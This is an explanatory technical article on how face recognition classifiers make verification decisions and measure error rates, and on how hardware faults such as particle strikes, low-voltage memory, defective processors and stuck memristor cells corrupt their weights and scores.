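# Robustness of face recognition classifiers to hardware faults and fault injection

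## How a face classifier decides and how often it errs on sound hardware

A face classifier is a computer system that makes a decision about identity from an image of a face. Phones use face classifiers to unlock the screen, border gates to compare travellers with their passport photographs, and police forces to search collections of mugshots. The memory chips and processors that run these systems occasionally make errors. For example, a stored bit may flip from 0 to 1, or a circuit may return the wrong product of two numbers. A classifier is robust to hardware faults to the extent that its decisions stay the same when such faults occur. Engineers measure this robustness by fault injection, which means deliberately causing or simulating faults and observing how the decisions change.

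Face classifiers also make mistakes on hardware that works properly, such as misidentifying someone who has turned their head or has a twin. The rate of these mistakes is the natural error rate. Any fault test needs this rate as a baseline, because a faulty system would have made some of its errors even without the fault.

### From an image to a decision

At a border gate, a camera photographs a traveller and the system decides whether she is the person in the passport. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes the usual steps as detection, alignment, feature extraction and matching, sometimes with an extra step that corrects for pose or lighting.

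Detection means finding the face and drawing a box around it. If the detector finds no face, the process ends without a comparison, and testers count the event separately as a failure to capture. Grother, Ngan and Watson describe a trade-off at this step in *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a 2024 slide deck from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A system that doesn't check image quality has no failures to capture. Adding a check that turns away poor images causes some, but reduces wrong rejections at the later comparison.

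In the alignment step, software locates landmarks such as the eyes and nose, then rotates and scales the picture so they fall in standard positions. Kilany and Mahfouz cite FaceNet, a Google network, whose accuracy on the public test set Labeled Faces in the Wild rose from 98.87% to 99.63% with alignment, which removed about two thirds of the errors.

The aligned picture then goes into a deep neural network, which computes the embedding: a list of numbers that comes out similar for images of one person. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, used 128 numbers per face. They trained the network on triplets, each with two images of one person ($a$ and $p$) and one image of somebody else ($n$), and penalised it unless

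$$\|f(a)-f(p)\|^2 + 0.2 < \|f(a)-f(n)\|^2,$$

where $f$ is the embedding and 0.2 is a safety margin. Because the training rewards distances rather than names, the network also works on people who were absent from the training set.

FaceNet scales every embedding to length 1, so the squared distance $D$ between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ lies between 0 and 4. Many systems instead use the similarity $s = u \cdot v$, which carries the same information because $D = 2 - 2s$ for embeddings of length 1. In one illustration by Schroff and colleagues, a threshold of $D = 1.1$, equivalent to $s = 0.45$, correctly classifies every pair of faces shown.

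When the traveller enrolled, the system computed an embedding from her passport photograph and stored it as the template. At the gate, the system computes another embedding, the probe, from the camera image. It then calculates a similarity score between the two and declares a match if the score is at or above a threshold that the system's owner chooses.

The score is not a probability, and it has no standard scale. Grother and colleagues compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from Idemia scored the pair 7438.78, and one from Paravision scored it 0.38308. Both scores indicated a strong match. A threshold therefore applies only to the algorithm it was set for.

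### Two ways to be wrong

A threshold can fail in two directions. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of one person with themselves that it wrongly rejects. For a threshold $t$:

$$\text{FMR}(t) = \frac{\text{different-person comparisons with } s \ge t}{\text{all different-person comparisons}}$$

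$$\text{FNMR}(t) = \frac{\text{same-person comparisons with } s < t}{\text{all same-person comparisons}}$$

Some papers use other terms. Schroff and colleagues call the FMR the "false accept rate" and use "validation rate" for 1 minus the FNMR.

An invented set of twenty comparisons shows how the two rates pull against each other.

| Comparison | Similarity scores |
| --- | --- |
| Same person | 0.91, 0.86, 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.69, 0.63, 0.58, 0.47, 0.36 |
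| Different people | 0.61, 0.52, 0.44, 0.38, 0.33, 0.27, 0.21, 0.15, 0.08, 0.02 |

| Threshold | FMR | FNMR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.60 | 10% | 30% |
| 0.65 | 0% | 40% |

No threshold classifies every pair correctly here, because one pair of strangers scores 0.61 and one person scores only 0.36 against their own template. Raising the threshold rejects more strangers but also more rightful users. An FNMR without its FMR is close to meaningless, and so is a bare claim of "99.5% accurate", as Grother and colleagues warn. FaceNet's 99.63% accuracy combines both kinds of error, so it can't be compared with an FNMR at a stated FMR.

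Ten comparisons between different people cannot show a nonzero false match rate (FMR) below 10%. Real systems aim for one in a hundred thousand or one in a million, so a tester needs millions of such comparisons to see even a handful of false matches. Schroff and colleagues computed their rates on blocks of 100,000 by 100,000 images, or ten billion pairs per block.

### Verification, search and closed-set classification

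The gate performs one-to-one verification, comparing one probe with one template and either accepting or rejecting the match. Exam software does the same. In *Watching the watchers*, Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered Examplify, which checks a law student's face against an existing photograph before the exam and can repeat the check during it.

In one-to-many search, the system compares a probe with a gallery of $N$ templates and returns the best candidates. It may apply a threshold or leave the judgement to a person. NIST's examples are police investigation after an event, which uses no threshold, and aircraft boarding, which uses one. The errors have different names here. A "miss" is a failure to find a person who is in the gallery, and a "false alarm" is a match with the wrong person.

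False alarms pile up with the size of the gallery. If a search amounts to $N$ independent comparisons, somebody who is not in the gallery triggers a false alarm with probability

$$1-(1-\text{FMR})^N.$$

With an FMR of one in a million and a gallery of 1.6 million people, the chance of a false alarm in a search is about 80%. Reducing it to 1% would require an FMR of about six in a billion. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* cautions that the formula is only a guide, because some search algorithms do more than run $N$ comparisons and sort the results. Good algorithms can achieve low error rates even in large galleries. Grother and colleagues show one vendor's miss rate falling from 31% in 2018 to under 0.3% in 2023, with 1.6 million people in the gallery and false alarms held at 1%.

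Closed-set classification is a different task, in which the network has one output for each identity on a fixed list and the system picks the identity with the largest output. It uses no template or threshold, and it cannot answer "none of these". Schroff and colleagues describe how earlier developers trained face networks this way and then used an inner layer as the embedding.

Most research on hardware faults measures closed-set accuracy, typically on general images of animals, vehicles and household objects. If a fault shrinks all the outputs together, the largest one may still be largest, so accuracy doesn't change. But a face verifier compares each score with a fixed threshold, and closed-set accuracy doesn't show how many scores would cross it. Few fault studies use one-to-one verification, the task that FMR and FNMR measure directly.

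### Current natural error rates

NIST continually tests commercial and academic algorithms in its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). The figures below come from Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a summary of NIST's table as of 19 October 2026, with one algorithm for each of 451 developers. Neurotechnology competes in the test, but the lowest error rates in its summary all belong to rivals.

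| Images compared | FMR | Lowest FNMR | Median FNMR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mugshot with mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa with border, heads turned 45° or more apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border photo with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
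| Border photo with kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The type of image changes the result as much as the choice of algorithm. Operators take the border photos with webcams, in a hurry and sometimes against a bright background. The kiosks take photos without an operator, and many show a head tilted well down or a face partly out of frame. Even the best algorithm rejects one legitimate user in thirty on kiosk photos, compared with one in five hundred on mugshots.

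The best algorithms also make far fewer errors than typical ones. On border photos, the median developer's FNMR is about seventeen times the lowest. The median is high because the algorithms in the bottom half of the table perform poorly. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that an algorithm ranked 112th in this category, in an edition with more than 350 algorithms, still had an FNMR of 1.08%.

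Differences between older and current tables may not reflect a trend in accuracy, because the tests have changed. NIST closed the programme until September 2025 to upgrade its computers and bring in new datasets, as Biometric Update reported in *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025). The border set now includes children from the age of 12, whereas Neurotechnology's record of the March 2023 results describes it as adults only. The current kiosk test also leaves out pairs of strangers of different sex, who are easier to tell apart and were included in 2023.

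Some of the benchmarks may no longer distinguish well between the best algorithms. ROC (2024), another vendor in the test, argued that some have saturated and that NIST should report FNMR at lower FMRs. As a vendor near the top, ROC has an interest in harder tests that would set it apart from competitors, but the mugshot row supports its claim of saturation.

None of these numbers can replace a measurement of a particular system's natural error rate. Examplify ran face-api.js, a freely available package with public pretrained models. Burgess and colleagues compared those models with state-of-the-art alternatives and found significant accuracy problems in all of them. Before injecting faults into a research network or an open package, a tester has to measure its FMR and FNMR on the same images.

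### Why sound systems err

Most wrong rejections happen because the face looks different in the two pictures. Pose is the clearest case in NIST's data. When the head angles differ by 45° or more, the median FNMR on visa and border photos rises from 0.78% to 3.85%, while the best algorithm's FNMR rises by only a tenth of a percentage point. Expression and anything that covers the face, such as sunglasses, also lower the score.

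Poor lighting causes errors by limiting the detail a camera records. Dark skin reflects less light, and many cameras record only 256 levels of brightness, so an underexposed picture of a dark-skinned face may lack the detail the network needs. An overexposed picture of a fair-skinned face may lack it too.

Twelve years of ageing now has little effect on error rates for adults. The median FNMR on mugshots rises from 0.44% to 0.61%, and the best figure does not rise. However, Grother and colleagues report that teenagers had higher miss rates than adults in searches with photographs taken ten or more years apart.

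False matches can occur even in perfect photographs when two people look alike. Identical twins are the extreme case, but ordinary siblings can also be similar enough. Grother and colleagues show that two leading algorithms accepted a pair of close relatives with scores that fewer than one in a million pairs of strangers would reach. Apple claims an FMR of about one in a million for Face ID, but says the probability of a false match is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

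Both error rates differ between demographic groups, FMR much more than FNMR. Grother and colleagues report that FNMR varies by about a factor of three; for one US algorithm it ranged from 0.16% to 0.54% by country of birth. FMR can vary by a factor of a thousand. With many algorithms it is highest for women, the elderly and people from East Asia, South Asia and Africa, though some algorithms developed in China have their lowest FMR on East Asian faces. NIST attributes the differences to score distributions that are higher for one group than for another, which can happen when the training images contain too few people from the higher-scoring group. An algorithm with an overall FMR of one in a million can therefore produce false matches far more often between members of the same group.

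People can also fool a face classifier on working hardware with a mask, a blended photograph of two faces, or carefully computed noise in the image. These attacks on the input are not part of the natural error rate or the study of hardware faults.

### The same system as stored bits

The network is stored in memory as a long list of weights, the multipliers set during training. The larger FaceNet design has 140 million weights, and the smallest version for phones has 4.3 million. Two layers near the end of the larger network hold about 137 million of its weights, so a fault that strikes a random weight in that network will nearly always land in one of those two layers.

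Developers commonly store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. One bit gives the sign $S$, eight bits give an exponent $E$ and the remaining 23 give a fraction $F$ between 0 and 1. For ordinary values the number is

$$(-1)^S \times (1+F) \times 2^{E-127}.$$

The weight 0.15625, for example, is $1.25 \times 2^{-3}$. In this format the large FaceNet occupies about 4.5 billion bits.

Developers often convert the weights to 8-bit integers to save memory and time. Each weight becomes a whole number from −128 to 127, which is multiplied by a scale factor shared across a group of weights to recover an approximate real value. With a scale of 0.01, the stored integer 15 means 0.15. The same network then needs about 1.1 billion bits. The harm done by one wrong bit depends on its position and on the format.

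Besides the weights, a hardware fault can corrupt the face templates, the stored threshold, or the network's intermediate values. Templates stay in storage for years (FaceNet's take 128 bytes per face), and the network produces millions of intermediate values for every image.

### Words for what goes wrong

A hardware fault is a physical defect or disturbance that changes a stored bit or a computed value. Engineers sort faults by how long they last.

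A transient fault has a temporary cause. For example, a particle of radiation can flip a bit in a memory cell without damaging the cell, but the wrong bit may stay until something rewrites it. If the bit belongs to a weight, the classifier uses the wrong weight for every face until the software reloads the network. If the disturbance hits a multiplication instead, it may spoil the result for one traveller without affecting the next. A flipped bit in a person's template affects only comparisons with that person, possibly for as long as the template exists.

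A permanent fault remains in the circuit even after the network is reloaded. The standard example is a memory cell stuck at 0 or 1. The fault does no harm while the correct bit equals the stuck value, so it can go unnoticed until an update requires the opposite bit in that cell.

Some hardware faults are easy to detect because the program crashes or a memory check reports an error. Silent data corruption is a wrong output that raises no alarm. It is hard to spot in a face classifier because the final output is only "match" or "no match", and either looks normal. If a fault makes a gate turn a traveller away, the officer will probably blame the lighting and ask her to try again. When a fault lets a stranger through, there may be no visible sign of the error.

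## Choosing which hardware faults to test for

A fault test starts from a fault model, which is a stated assumption about which bits or values go wrong, how often and for how long. All of these vary with the physical cause. A neutron strike can flip a bit in a phone's memory once, while a defective multiplier in a processor can return wrong products for years. A tester who only flips random bits in the weights will learn something about the effects of neutron strikes but almost nothing about the effects of a defective multiplier.

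### Particle strikes

Most radiation-induced bit flips at ground level come from neutrons, which cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. A neutron carries no charge, but when it hits an atomic nucleus in a chip, the collision throws out charged fragments that leave a trail of free charge. If a memory cell collects enough of that charge, its bit flips.

A wrong activation, a value that one layer passes to the next, disappears once the network has finished with the image, but a wrong weight may last for months on a door reader that rarely reloads its network.

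To measure how sensitive a chip is, engineers put it in a neutron beam and count the errors. The result is a cross section, in square centimetres:

$$\sigma = \frac{\text{number of errors}}{\text{neutrons per cm}^2}.$$

Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Exploration of System-on-Chip with Multi-bit-width Accelerator*, spent four days testing a small processor connected to a neural accelerator, a circuit built for neural network arithmetic. The system ran LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits. The processor core had the highest neutron cross section for critical errors, $1.23 \times 10^{-6}$ cm², or one critical error for about every 810,000 neutrons per square centimetre. In the accelerator, about 72% of events were tolerable.

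The weakest components were the memories that hold the processor's instructions and data, followed by the accelerator's control registers. A wrong value in a control register can hang the whole system. A test that injects faults only into weights will therefore miss many of the failures that particle strikes cause, though a hang is easier to notice than a false match.

Cheng and colleagues built their system on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the owner defines after manufacture by loading configuration bits. Many FPGAs keep these bits in ordinary memory cells, where a strike changes the circuit itself until the device reloads its configuration. The cross section above comes from an FPGA with flash configuration memory, which resists neutrons. The cross section was 43% higher on an FPGA without that protection.

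*Enhancement of Deep Neural Network Recognition on MPSoC with Single Event Upset* (2023) tested five networks that read handwritten digits by flipping 50,000 configuration bits in each, one at a time. The design software had listed these bits as essential, so a random strike would do harm less often than these flips. Between 3.7% and 6.1% of the flips halted the system, and up to 0.5% stopped it from transferring the test images. More often, the network kept running but its accuracy changed.

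Of those changes, 24% to 33% were improvements. The paper presents the best one as an 8.72% enhancement, which appears to mean that misread digits fell by 36, from 413, in a test of 10,000. Accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point. The researchers picked the best of 50,000 flips using the same test images they scored it on, so part of the gain is probably luck.

### Memory at low voltage

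Accelerators keep weights and activations in on-chip static random-access memory (SRAM). The energy of each access is roughly proportional to the square of the supply voltage, so designers of low-power chips have a strong reason to lower the voltage. But small differences between transistors make some cells weaker than others, and below a minimum safe voltage, $V_{\min}$, the weakest cells start to fail.

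Ordinary products run well above this voltage limit, $V_{\min}$. *MoRS* (Yüksel, Salami and colleagues, 2021) uses data from FPGA boards that normally run at 1 V and have no memory faults until the voltage drops to about 0.6 V. A tester needs to consider low-voltage faults only if the system's designer has deliberately set the voltage below $V_{\min}$ or an attacker could lower it.

Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, describe how the faults behave. Below $V_{\min}$, the probability $p$ that a cell is faulty rises exponentially as the voltage $V$ falls. One way to write this is

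$$p(V) = p_0\, e^{k(V_{\min}-V)},$$

where the tester fits the constants $p_0$ and $k$ to measurements of the memory.

Each chip has its own fixed pattern of faulty cells. To simulate one chip, the tester draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 once for each cell and treats cell $i$ as faulty whenever $u_i \le p(V)$. Lowering the voltage then adds faulty cells without removing any, as generally happens in real memory. To simulate another chip, the tester draws new numbers.

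A faulty cell doesn't have to fail every time. If it returns the wrong bit on any one access with probability $q$, the average bit error rate, meaning the share of bits that are wrong, is

$$\text{bit error rate} = p(V) \times q.$$

Stutz and colleagues show memory maps in which each cell has its own flip probability, from zero to one. Their simulations use the simpler case of $q = 1$, in which a faulty cell always flips its bit.

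For a face classifier, $q$ determines whether the errors repeat. If only the weights are in low-voltage memory and $q = 1$, the classifier uses the same wrong weights for every face, and comparing the same two photographs again gives the same score. With $q = 0.5$, about half of the faulty cells give a wrong value on each read, so the score can change between attempts and a retry may succeed.

Some researchers assume that a faulty memory cell is stuck at 0 or 1 instead of flipping whatever bit it holds. If zeros and ones are equally common, a stuck cell holds the right value half the time, so the same number of faulty cells produces half as many wrong bits as it would with flips. Testers should therefore state which assumption they use.

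Yüksel and colleagues used data from an experiment that lowered each board's memory voltage in 10-millivolt steps until the board stopped working. The VC707 board reached 0.54 V with 0.07% of its bits faulty, while the KC705-B board reached 0.53 V with only 0.005% faulty. Both use 28-nanometre technology, and even boards of the same model had different fault patterns.

Toca-Díaz, Gran Tejero and Valero (2024), in *Shift-and-Safe*, used the MoRS software to extend the VC707 data to voltages at which the real board doesn't run. They report that 1.11% of 16-bit activations have at least one faulty bit at 0.54 V, rising to 6.87% at 0.53 V, 23.79% at 0.52 V and 55.9% at 0.51 V. If bits fail independently, a share $w$ of faulty activations corresponds to a share $1-(1-w)^{1/16}$ of faulty bits. At 0.54 V this gives 0.07%, which agrees with the measurement.

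| Memory | Voltage | Faulty bits | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VC707 | 0.60 V | Limit of safe operation | Measured |
| VC707 | 0.54 V | 0.07% | Measured |
| KC705-B | 0.59 V | Limit of safe operation | Measured |
| KC705-B | 0.53 V | 0.005% | Measured |
| VC707, simulated | 0.53 V | 0.44% | Extrapolated |
| VC707, simulated | 0.52 V | 1.7% | Extrapolated |
| VC707, simulated | 0.51 V | 5.0% | Extrapolated |

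The extrapolated rate rises about sixfold in the first step below 0.54 V, but only threefold in the last. If the extrapolation is right, a pure exponential fitted near 0.54 V would overestimate the damage at lower voltages.

The VC707's memory holds 33.8 million bits, almost as many as the smallest FaceNet network would need with 8-bit weights. At 0.54 V, 23,706 of the memory's bits were faulty.

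The faults were also clustered. About 10% of the memory blocks contained all of them, so some layers of a network could have no faults while others had ten times the average rate. Yüksel and colleagues compared simulated faults with the real ones on two small image classifiers, LeNet-5 and cuda-convnet. Accuracy differed from the real result by up to 23.2% when the simulation scattered faults at random, and by up to 6.21% when it reproduced the clustering.

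Stutz and colleagues nevertheless prefer random faults, because they wanted to train networks that tolerate errors on any chip, and a model that fits a few chips closely may not suit others. A tester who has the product can measure its fault map and test with that. Without the product, it makes more sense to simulate many chips, some with clustered faults, and report the spread of results as well as the average.

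Low voltage can corrupt the weights, the activations and the input image, since all three pass through the same kind of memory. Stutz and colleagues inject errors into the image once and into the activations after each block of layers. Toca-Díaz and colleagues concentrate on activations, because earlier work found that weights in fixed-point formats tolerate faults better.

These faults behave like permanent faults while the voltage stays low, but the cells work again when it rises. If a phone enrols its owner at normal voltage and later switches to a low-voltage mode, the probe has errors but the template doesn't. A test that computes both at low voltage would miss this mismatch.

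### Defective and ageing processors

A chip can leave the factory with a flaw that the manufacturer's tests don't catch, or develop one in use. If the flaw is in an arithmetic unit, the chip may multiply certain inputs incorrectly and otherwise work normally. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits so that it can detect or repair a limited number of flipped bits, but it can't detect this error because the product is already wrong when it reaches the memory.

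Large computer fleets provide the best data on such chips. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 in every million chips at Google have a defect that escaped factory testing, and that about 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption. The industry expects at most 100 to 500 escapes per million, counting defects of every kind. According to the blog Computer Architecture Today, manufacturers aim for 100 defective parts per million in commercial chips and close to zero in chips for cars.

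According to VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors*, Meta found that about one in a thousand devices silently corrupts data, and it attributes this to the silicon rather than cosmic rays. The rate at Alibaba was lower. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested over a million processors during 32 months and identified 361 per million that silently corrupt data.

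| Fleet | Chips causing silent data corruption, per million | Range between chip designs or platforms | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | About 1,000 | 318 to 1,857 | Mitra and colleagues |
| Alibaba | 361 | 8 to 929 | Wang and colleagues |
| Meta | About 1,000 | Not given | VentureBeat |

The differences partly reflect how thoroughly each company tests its chips. No test suite catches every bad chip, and Mitra and colleagues describe their platform figures as a lower bound. Newer chips are not clearly better in either the Google or the Alibaba data. For comparison, Meta (2025) puts the historical rate of bit flips from soft errors, such as those caused by particles, at one fault per million devices.

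These figures count bad chips rather than wrong results. Among the bad processors that Google tested, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. For defective machine learning accelerators running real training jobs, it was about one every 45 days. Averaging these errors over a fleet would hide the problem, because nearly all chips make none and a few make them repeatedly. A useful test therefore simulates one bad chip and measures the effect on everyone who uses it.

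Some faulty chips produce errors far more often than others. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 graphics processors (GPUs) that had silently corrupted data at ByteDance. When they repeated the computations that had exposed each fault, one GPU could fail every time, while another failed about once in a hundred million attempts. The paper gives no rate for the whole fleet, but it cites a training run at Meta on 16,000 GPUs, whose figures work out to about one interruption from silent corruption every eight days.

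The companies report different results for when faults appear. Alibaba's tests before production found 90% of the bad processors. On one platform, Google found only 12% of defective machines in the last few days of testing before use, though this count includes defects that don't corrupt data silently. At ByteDance, a quarter of the cases appeared before deployment, and 40% appeared around a year after it.

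Zheng and colleagues attribute the faults to ageing, as repeated heavy computation gradually changes the resistance of the circuits. Mitra and colleagues describe some defects as early-life failures, which pass the factory tests and get worse in use. They don't regard end-of-life ageing as the expected cause, because their chips usually failed much earlier. The two accounts may overlap, since a weak circuit could pass its tests and wear out within a year. In either case, a chip that passes its tests at installation may still make arithmetic errors later. A door reader probably ages more slowly than a GPU that trains language models around the clock, but data from these fleets can't show by how much.

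In about half of the faulty Alibaba processors, only one core was defective. The vulnerable functions included floating-point and vector arithmetic, which neural networks use heavily. When floating-point results were wrong, the flipped bits were more likely to be in the fraction, where they change the value only slightly. In a face classifier, an error this small would matter mainly for scores close to the threshold.

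Whether a faulty GPU makes errors can also depend on the number format. Zheng and colleagues looked more closely at four GPUs that made errors in matrix multiplication. Three failed in 32-bit floating point and two in 8-bit integer arithmetic, but all four computed correctly in the two 16-bit formats. Four GPUs are too few to rank the formats, but these results show that a face network could fail in one format and work in another on the same machine.

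Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of ByteDance's defective GPUs, because the errors depended on the exact operation and input values. A tester who suspects that a machine is defective should run the actual face classifier on it with real face images, and compare the embeddings bit for bit with those from a healthy machine of the same type. The software must use a fixed order of operations, or rounding differences will look like faults.

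### Stuck cells in memristor arrays

A memristor is a component whose electrical resistance can be set with voltage pulses. Researchers use arrays of them to store a network's weights and multiply by them in the same place, which saves the energy of moving data. Each input value becomes a voltage $V_i$ on a row, each cell has a conductance $G_{ij}$ (the inverse of its resistance), and the current in column $j$ is the sum

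$$I_j = \sum_i V_i G_{ij}.$$

A pair of memristors usually represents one weight, as the difference between their conductances. This allows negative weights.

A stuck memristor cell no longer responds to the pulses that set its resistance, so the fault is permanent and corrupts a weight. *Synapse-Neuron-Aware Training Scheme of Defect-Tolerant Neural Networks with Defective Memristor Crossbars* (An, Oh and colleagues, 2022) cites measurements in which about 10% of cells were stuck at low resistance and 4% at high resistance.

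Cells stuck at low resistance are worse than cells stuck at high resistance. The memristor that An and colleagues measured had a resistance of 10,000 ohms in its low state and 1,000,000 ohms in its high state. At the same input voltage, one cell stuck low therefore passes as much current as a hundred cells in the high state, and can distort the sum for its whole column.

Li, Belkin and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient and self-adaptive in-situ learning in multilayer memristor neural networks*, built a 128-by-64 memristor array in which 11% of the cells were stuck, typically at high resistance. They trained a network directly on the array, so that the working cells could adjust to make up for the stuck ones, and it classified 91.71% of handwritten digits correctly. In simulations, a network trained this way still exceeded 60% accuracy with half of its cells stuck at high resistance.

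Accuracy fell much faster when the researchers simulated training a network elsewhere and then loading its weights into a faulty array. A company that trains one face network and copies it to every device would be doing the same thing, so its testers should load the finished weights into simulated arrays with different stuck cells, covering both kinds of fault. A total fault rate of about 11% to 14% would match the published arrays, although a mature factory process might do better.

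### Matching faults to deployments

Which of these faults to test for depends on the hardware. Testers can skip memristor faults for a phone that has no memristors, and low-voltage faults for a border gate that runs its memory at the rated voltage. For ordinary processors, they should begin with defective arithmetic, because the fleet data suggest that it affects far more devices than particle strikes do. That evidence comes from data centres, however, and the rate may differ for the chips in phones and door readers.

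Particle strikes matter more for a device that runs for months without reloading its weights, especially if its memory lacks ECC. Cloud servers usually have ECC, and Zheng and colleagues ruled out memory as the source of the corruption they investigated at ByteDance. Satellites are the extreme case for radiation because they operate above the protection of the atmosphere. They seldom run face recognition, but a face classifier on a crewed spacecraft would face the same risk.

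Attackers can also cause faults, for example with Rowhammer (flipping bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows), voltage glitches or lasers. The risk depends on who can run programs on the device or touch it. The priorities in the table are judgements based on the physical causes and the fleet data, not on measurements of face classifiers in service.

| Fault | Phone | Door reader | Border gate | Shared cloud server | Satellite |
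| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Particle strike on weights, activations or templates | Low priority | Test, especially without ECC | Test, especially without ECC | Low priority with ECC | Test first |
| Particle strike on FPGA configuration | Only if it has an FPGA | Only if it has an FPGA | Only if it has an FPGA | Only if it has an FPGA | Test first if it has an FPGA |
| Low-voltage memory | Only if it runs below $V_{\min}$ | Only if it runs below $V_{\min}$ | Unlikely to apply | Unlikely to apply | Only if it runs below $V_{\min}$ |
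| Defective or ageing processor | Test first | Test first | Test first | Test first | Test |
| Stuck memristor cells | Only if it has memristors | Only if it has memristors | Unlikely to apply | Unlikely to apply | Only if it has memristors |
| Deliberate faults | Test: malicious apps, stolen phones | Test: attackers can reach the device | Lower priority if staff guard the equipment | Test: other customers run programs on the same machine | Low priority: hard to reach |

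## How a flipped bit becomes a wrong match

Take a weight of 0.05 somewhere in a face network. In 32-bit floating point it is $1.6 \times 2^{-5}$, and the memory holds its exponent as 122, or 01111010 in binary. If a fault flips the first of those eight bits, the exponent becomes 250 and the weight becomes

$$1.6 \times 2^{250-127} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{37}.$$

If the fault flips the lowest fraction bit instead, the weight changes by about $4 \times 10^{-9}$, far too little to affect a decision.

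Nearly every weight is most vulnerable at its top exponent bit. That bit is 0 in any nonzero weight between −1 and 1, and flipping it to 1 multiplies the weight by $2^{128}$. Flipping another exponent bit does less harm. It changes 0.05 to 0.8, 0.1 or a value closer to zero, depending on the bit, while flipping the sign bit gives −0.05.

The same weight stored as an 8-bit integer with a step of 0.01 is 5, or 00000101. The first bit counts for −128, so flipping it gives −123, or −1.23. This error is serious, but a single flip in this format can't change a weight by more than 1.28.

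| Format | 0.05 after the most damaging flip | Change from flipping the lowest bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit floating point | $1.7 \times 10^{37}$ | 0.000000004 |
| bfloat16 (16 bits, 8 of them exponent) | $1.7 \times 10^{37}$ | 0.0002 |
| 16-bit floating point (5 exponent bits) | About 3,300 | 0.00003 |
| 8-bit integer, step 0.01 | −1.23 | 0.01 |

In floating point, then, one bit in each weight carries most of the danger. In the integer format, each bit does twice as much damage as the one below it. If a fault is equally likely to flip any of the eight bits, the expected squared error is

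$$\frac{0.01^2}{8}\sum_{i=0}^{7}4^i \approx 0.27,$$

and the top two bits account for 94% of it.

### Which bits matter in real networks

Experiments on image classifiers broadly agree with this arithmetic. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, simulated single bit flips in an accelerator running four networks. ConvNet classified CIFAR-10's small images into ten classes, and AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN classified ImageNet photographs into a thousand. In floating point, only flips in the high exponent bits were likely to change the top-ranked class. Flips from 0 to 1 did more harm than flips from 1 to 0, because correct values cluster around zero and a 0-to-1 flip in the exponent moves a value away from it.

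They also tested fixed-point formats, which are integers with an assumed binary point. In CaffeNet, flipping bit 30 of a 32-bit number changed the winning class in 26.65% of cases when the format had 21 integer bits (a range of about ±2 million), but in 0.22% when it had five (±32). A format with far more range than the network needs therefore makes the network more vulnerable to bit flips.

The benefit of a narrower format varies between networks. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025), a later review of the work, lists the probability that one fault changes the winning class. For NiN, it was 1.62% in 32-bit floating point and 0.28% in 16-bit. For AlexNet, it was 0.38% in 32-bit and 0.32% in 16-bit, which is almost no difference.

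*From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much harsher test on 16 newer models. The test flipped the same bit position in every value of the chosen part of a network, mostly in values that the network computes rather than in stored weights. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, stayed within one percentage point of its normal ImageNet accuracy when any one of the lowest 24 bit positions of the 32-bit format was flipped. Since that format has 23 fraction bits, the network evidently tolerated flips in the lowest exponent bit too. In ViT-L/16, another ImageNet classifier, accuracy dropped abruptly from one bit position to the next. In 16-bit floating point, flipping the lowest exponent bit in 1% of values left its accuracy at about 80%, but flipping the next bit up reduced it to 76.3%.

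A face classifier may tolerate less error than ResNet-50, because any change in the embedding can shift a similarity score. The image generators in the same study are perhaps a closer comparison, because Mubarik and colleagues scored each output by its numerical distance from the fault-free image. The most sensitive generator tolerated flips only in the lowest 15 bits of the 32-bit format.

When bits were flipped at random, all 16 models stayed within 1% of their normal performance with up to one faulty value in 10,000, but got rapidly worse near one in 1,000. At 0.54 V, the VC707 board had faults in 1.11% of its 16-bit activations, about ten times the one-in-1,000 rate. A floating-point network with unprotected activations would probably fail at that voltage.

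Stuck bits follow the same pattern as flips. In tests on ViT-L/16, a language model and a speech recogniser, Mubarik and colleagues found that an exponent bit stuck at 1 pushed values towards overflow, while the same bit stuck at 0 was usually harmless.

Some fault tests save time by flipping only the important bits. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) concentrates on the sign bit and the eight exponent bits. These are 9 of the 32 bits in a weight, so if flips in the fraction bits are harmless, a flip in a randomly chosen bit would cause a failure only 28% as often as a flip in such a test.

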